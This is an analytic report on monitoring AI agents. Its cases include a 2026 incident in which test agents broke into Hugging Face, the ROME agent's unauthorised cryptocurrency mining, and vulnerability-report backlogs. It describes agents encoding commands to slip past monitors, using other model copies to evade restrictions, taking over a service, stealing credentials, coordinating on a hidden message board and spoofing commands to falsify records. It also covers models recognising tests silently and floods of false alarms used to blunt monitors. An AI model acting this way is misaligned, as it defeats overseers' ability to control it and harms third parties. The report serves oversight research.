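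These numbers are good evidence that volume needn't overwhelm a monitor. No more than one session in 10,000 led to a moderate alert, and one person spending half an hour on each could examine all 1,000 alerts in about three months. Some of the behaviour was worth examining, because agents had encoded commands to get them past monitors, called other copies of the model to get around restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet.

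The absence of severe alerts is harder to interpret. Suppose ten agents had done something severe. If the monitor caught one such case in ten, it would have had a 35% chance of raising no severe alert, and if it caught half, the chance would have been about 0.1%. The absence of alerts is therefore reassuring only if we know what share of severe cases the monitor catches, and OpenAI would have to stage severe cases to find out.

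OpenAI's one check was that the monitor flagged everything employees had reported independently. If employees had reported 20 cases, OpenAI could be 95% confident that the monitor caught at least 86% of the cases that employees notice. But an AI engaged in covert accumulation would be trying to keep employees from noticing.

The unmonitored 0.1% may also matter more than its size suggests. Out of 20 million sessions, it would be 20,000, mostly from unusual or local setups. An agent that understood the monitoring would tend to work in those setups. A much bigger gap was in work other than coding, which the 99.9% figure didn't cover.

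### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI later published a technical report with a timeline detailed enough to trace each warning to the decision that followed.

| Date in 2026 | What people or monitors noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
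| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a makeshift message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders of incident response still don't know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool detects a scan of the research network | Staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of a shared software service | Staff find that agents had taken control of the service, and rebuild it; hacking tests resume on 7 July |
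| 11–16 July | Hugging Face detects a break-in that began on 11 July | Hugging Face removes the intruders and publishes an account on 16 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learns of the break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual account activity at OpenAI | Staff begin stopping the test five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI links its agents to the break-in |

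Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives AI much of the credit for the company's response to a break-in. The company's monitoring uses a language model to separate serious security signals from daily noise, and connections between those signals exposed the break-in. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job Hugging Face says would usually take days.

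Detection was slower than the analysis. The intruders broke into Hugging Face early on a Saturday and moved through several of its systems over the weekend. The company wrote on the following Thursday that it had detected them "earlier this week", so they probably had at least most of a day, and perhaps two days, before anyone responded. Maschmeyer's description of the detection as almost instant therefore seems too generous. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day. The AI may have spotted the intruders while the people who could stop them were off work, though the company doesn't say so.

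Hugging Face also couldn't tell from its evidence of the break-in whose agents they were. Only OpenAI had the agents' records, and it didn't know that the agents had broken in. The companies made the connection when OpenAI warned Hugging Face about some stolen credentials, which Hugging Face recognised.

### Why the warnings didn't stop it

OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning had concentrated on coding and did not cover the hacking test, which was a research workload. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a cybersecurity tool that monitored the company's systems, so staff learned that something was scanning the network but had no monitor to show what the agents were planning.

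But staff made mistakes of judgement even with the evidence in front of them. On 27 June, they found out which test was responsible and that its agents were leaving one another messages, yet they still advised letting it run. OpenAI doesn't explain why. Perhaps they were reassured because they expected to see some hacking in a hacking test. On 5 July, they treated the compromised service as a security hole and closed it, but the agents were still inclined to look for holes. About a day after testing resumed, some of them were on the internet again.

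One team saw the message board in May and the responders came across it in June, but the leaders who could have ordered a wider shutdown in July didn't know it existed or what it meant. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate, who joins the response, and who may pause or end a run.

Alert volume seems to have contributed little to these failures, because people received the alerts and investigated them. Fatigue could still have played some part, since OpenAI doesn't say how many other alerts the same staff were handling. Other companies have had similar trouble. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models got into real computer systems during tests, and attributes them partly to poor operational security.

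Volume mattered much more afterwards, when people tried to work out what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on evidence that included more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents, some 700 of which had joined the attack. At one minute per item, one person would need about 29 working weeks to read them. The three investigators, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI. They handed much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. Their remit didn't cover OpenAI's response, so they can't confirm the company's account of who decided what.

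OpenAI reviewed old records and found that cheating had increased during the training of the main model behind the attack. Nobody could have read all those records by hand, but AI read millions of them after the incident and could have done so before. More AI can therefore make up for a shortage of human readers, but it wouldn't have changed the decision to let the test continue.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which now also covers training and testing, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI is evaluating its own monitor on a case it already knows, after improving its searches for this kind of behaviour. A day's warning is also short compared with the two weeks staff already had after the alert of 27 June.

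### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

The closest known case to covert accumulation involves ROME, an agent that researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba were training to program. Their paper *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by performing calculations for a payment network.

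The researchers first suspected a badly configured system or an outside intruder. But the violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. The researchers then compared the firewall's timestamps with the agent's records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code. Nobody had asked the agent to mine anything, and its tasks didn't require it.

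Accounts differ on how far the agent, ROME, got in mining cryptocurrency. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes the agent as "attempting" to mine, although the headline says it started. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) reports that alarms went off and the researchers stopped the agent. The researchers write that they saw it divert chips from training to mining, which implies that it did more than try, and the repeated violations suggest that the alarm didn't end them. They don't say how long the mining lasted, how much it earned or who would have received the coins. They describe the mining as a side effect of training an agent to use tools, and their account gives little reason to think that ROME had a plan for the money.

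The firewall detected ROME's mining because it checked for signs of ordinary crime. Human criminals have mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers for years, so security companies know what the traffic looks like. If ROME had used the same chips to write software for paying customers, the traffic might have looked like normal work. The researchers say their first warning came from the firewall, not the training curves, so the usual measures of training progress hadn't alerted them to the missing computing power.

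Being able to match the firewall's record with the agent's helped the researchers. A bank that noticed mining income arriving in an account would have only half of that evidence.

### Finding problems faster than people can fix them

AI has recently become very good at finding security flaws in software, and the results show what happens when detection speeds up and the response doesn't. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected companies access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and publishes a running count. The figures from Anthropic (2026) for 2 November are:

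| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The security company VulnCheck counts fewer fixes in the public ledger that accompanies these totals. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. On either count, at least 87% of the reported flaws remain unpatched. Patrick Garrity writes in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic has reported nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 more fixes.

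Reviewing the findings takes human time, as in the model by Catalini and colleagues. On 8 October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had reviewed about 6,000. Less than four weeks later, it had about 9,000 more possible flaws but had completed only a few hundred more reviews. Anthropic says it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity" and has begun sending unreviewed findings to maintainers who agree to take them.

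That moves the queue to somebody else. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports, analysed 34 of them and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. Yet the outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. The two rates can differ so much partly because the firms count a real bug as valid even if the maintainer has no reason to fix it, and partly because many reports now skip the firms. The same could happen with financial alerts if banks counted an alert as valid whenever the payment was actually unusual, while the police counted it as valid only if someone had committed a crime.

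Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down as early as May, when serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Companies fixing their own products have done better. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of patches, and that the software company Oracle is finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the flaws companies find and quietly patch in their own software don't appear in the public ledger. He thinks part of VulnCheck's criticism relies on a reading that Anthropic's figures don't support.

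So the backlog is longest where one organisation finds the flaw and somebody else, often a volunteer, has to fix it. With payments, too, the organisation that notices a problem may not be the one that can act on it. Anthropic says its model helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, but the bank had the evidence, the power to act and a customer about to lose money. If a cloud provider suspected that a customer was the manufacturer's purchasing agent, it would have to persuade the manufacturer or a bank to investigate.

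A long backlog isn't necessarily dangerous. Joos (2026) reports in *AI finds plenty of security flaws* that attackers had exploited only 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws that VulnCheck counted in the first half of 2026. If maintainers could tell which 14 mattered, they could leave the rest for later. But they have less time to do so, because among flaws that attackers do exploit, the median time from disclosure to first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80 in a year.

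### Stopping first and investigating later

Freezing an account or pausing an agent takes seconds, unlike patching software. A monitor could do it automatically and leave the investigation for later, at the price of stopping some honest activity. Let p be the chance that an alert is genuine, C the cost of an unnecessary pause, and H the harm that a pause would prevent if the alert is genuine. A pause is worth it on average if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, or:

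- p > C ÷ (C + H)

If pausing a hacking test costs $5,000 and an escaped agent could do $5 million of damage, the company should pause the test whenever an alert has more than about a 0.1% chance of being genuine, even if that means nearly 1,000 false alarms for each real one. If freezing the manufacturer's account for a day costs $20,000 and the fake invoice is for $300, the bank would have to be more than 98% sure the invoice was fake before freezing the account. Holding only the suspicious payment might cost $20, so the bank could do that when it was about 6% sure.

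The bank's calculation leaves out any harm the agent might later do with the money. Including that harm would justify pausing far more often, but most of it would fall on other people.

For its most serious alerts, OpenAI has adopted a rule that staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a system that would end a test if nobody answered the page, which would help most at night and at weekends.

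The rule would probably have made a difference on 19 July. The security tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, but staff didn't begin stopping the test until 17:37. At 14:43, agents were reading 956 stored passwords and keys, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. Even if the page had taken half an hour to arrive and staff had used their full half-hour, the pause would have come more than an hour and a half before the theft.

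The rule might not have helped on 27 June, because staff had attributed the activity to the company's own hacking test. If that explanation is enough to classify an alert as false, the test continues. A stricter rule would require staff to show that the agents were doing only what the test allowed.

Automatic pauses cause more disruption when alerts are frequent. Pausing an agent for half an hour after each of the 1,000 moderate coding alerts would have lost OpenAI only 500 agent-hours over tens of millions of sessions. But a payment monitor with 10,000 false alerts a day would hold up 10,000 honest payments a day. An AI could also set off false alarms on purpose until the bank made its monitor less sensitive, much like the burglars who attacked alarms during working hours.

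Automatic blocking can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in with commercial AI models, the safeguards blocked it because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

Even the owner of an AI may struggle to stop every copy. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that all work involving the family of models behind the attack had shut down. Six days later, they found and stopped another version that was still running with little traffic. The manufacturer's agent and its copies would be much harder to find and stop because they run on machines rented from several providers under different names.

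### When the monitor shares the agent's blind spots

If pauses are automatic, a bad case that the monitor misses may never reach a person. Catalini and colleagues worry that an AI monitor will miss the same things as the AI it watches. To see how much overlapping mistakes matter, suppose a monitor misses 10% of bad sessions. Adding a second monitor that also misses 10%, but whose mistakes are independent, reduces the share that both miss to 1%. If the second monitor is closely related to the first and catches only half of what the first missed, the share is 5%. A much weaker monitor that misses 30% of bad sessions, but whose mistakes are independent, would be a better addition than the closely related one because it would reduce the share to 3%.

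OpenAI relies mainly on its most powerful models to monitor coding agents, but it also runs other monitors on the same sessions, including older models. The monitors' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same company trained them all, partly by similar methods.

A monitor might also recognise misbehaviour and not report it. OpenAI hadn't found this among its coding agents by March, and it thinks their misbehaviour came mostly from an excessive focus on completing the task. The July incident shows that agents can cooperate without being told to. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk because the results would help the group. But those agents shared the goal of finding a way to cheat on the test, and a monitor with a different job would have less reason to join them.

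The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale spoofing, in which the agent appeared to run one command but ran another, in about 7% of the transcripts they checked. OpenAI says none of the tampering it saw changed the logs its monitors read. Both statements could be true if the log correctly records a command that no longer does what its name suggests. A monitor that relied on the name would still be misled, so it needs a separate record of what the computer did.

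Most of the agents' plans were visible in their written reasoning, but later models' reasoning may be harder to monitor. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. OpenAI's estimate of a day's warning may therefore be too optimistic for future incidents, even if it is accurate for the break-in.

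One response is to look inside the model, and Anthropic has trained a pair of models to do this. One translates a model's internal activity into English, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the translation. If the reconstruction is close, the translation has probably kept much of the information. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that these translations suggested Claude Opus 4.6 recognised more than 5% of the test situations as tests in 10 of 16 evaluations, though in most of them its written reasoning hardly ever mentioned this.

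This complicates the advice to check monitors with planted cases. An agent that realises a case is staged may behave better than usual, or misbehave less realistically, without writing down that it has noticed. The monitor's score would then poorly predict how it performs on real misbehaviour.

Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that read a model's internal activity. But in December 2026 its interpretability team, which studies how models work inside, said these tools weren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. The tools' translations of this activity can sound convincing and still be wrong, and there is usually no independent record of the model's reasoning to check them against.

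Ordinary security tools don't have this problem. The firewall that caught ROME and the tool that warned OpenAI on 27 June and 19 July monitored network traffic and account activity, which don't change when a model stops writing down its reasoning. But these tools can only detect an agent whose actions look like an attack. The manufacturer's purchasing agent scans no networks and steals no passwords, so a firewall would report nothing when the agent submitted its weekly invoice.
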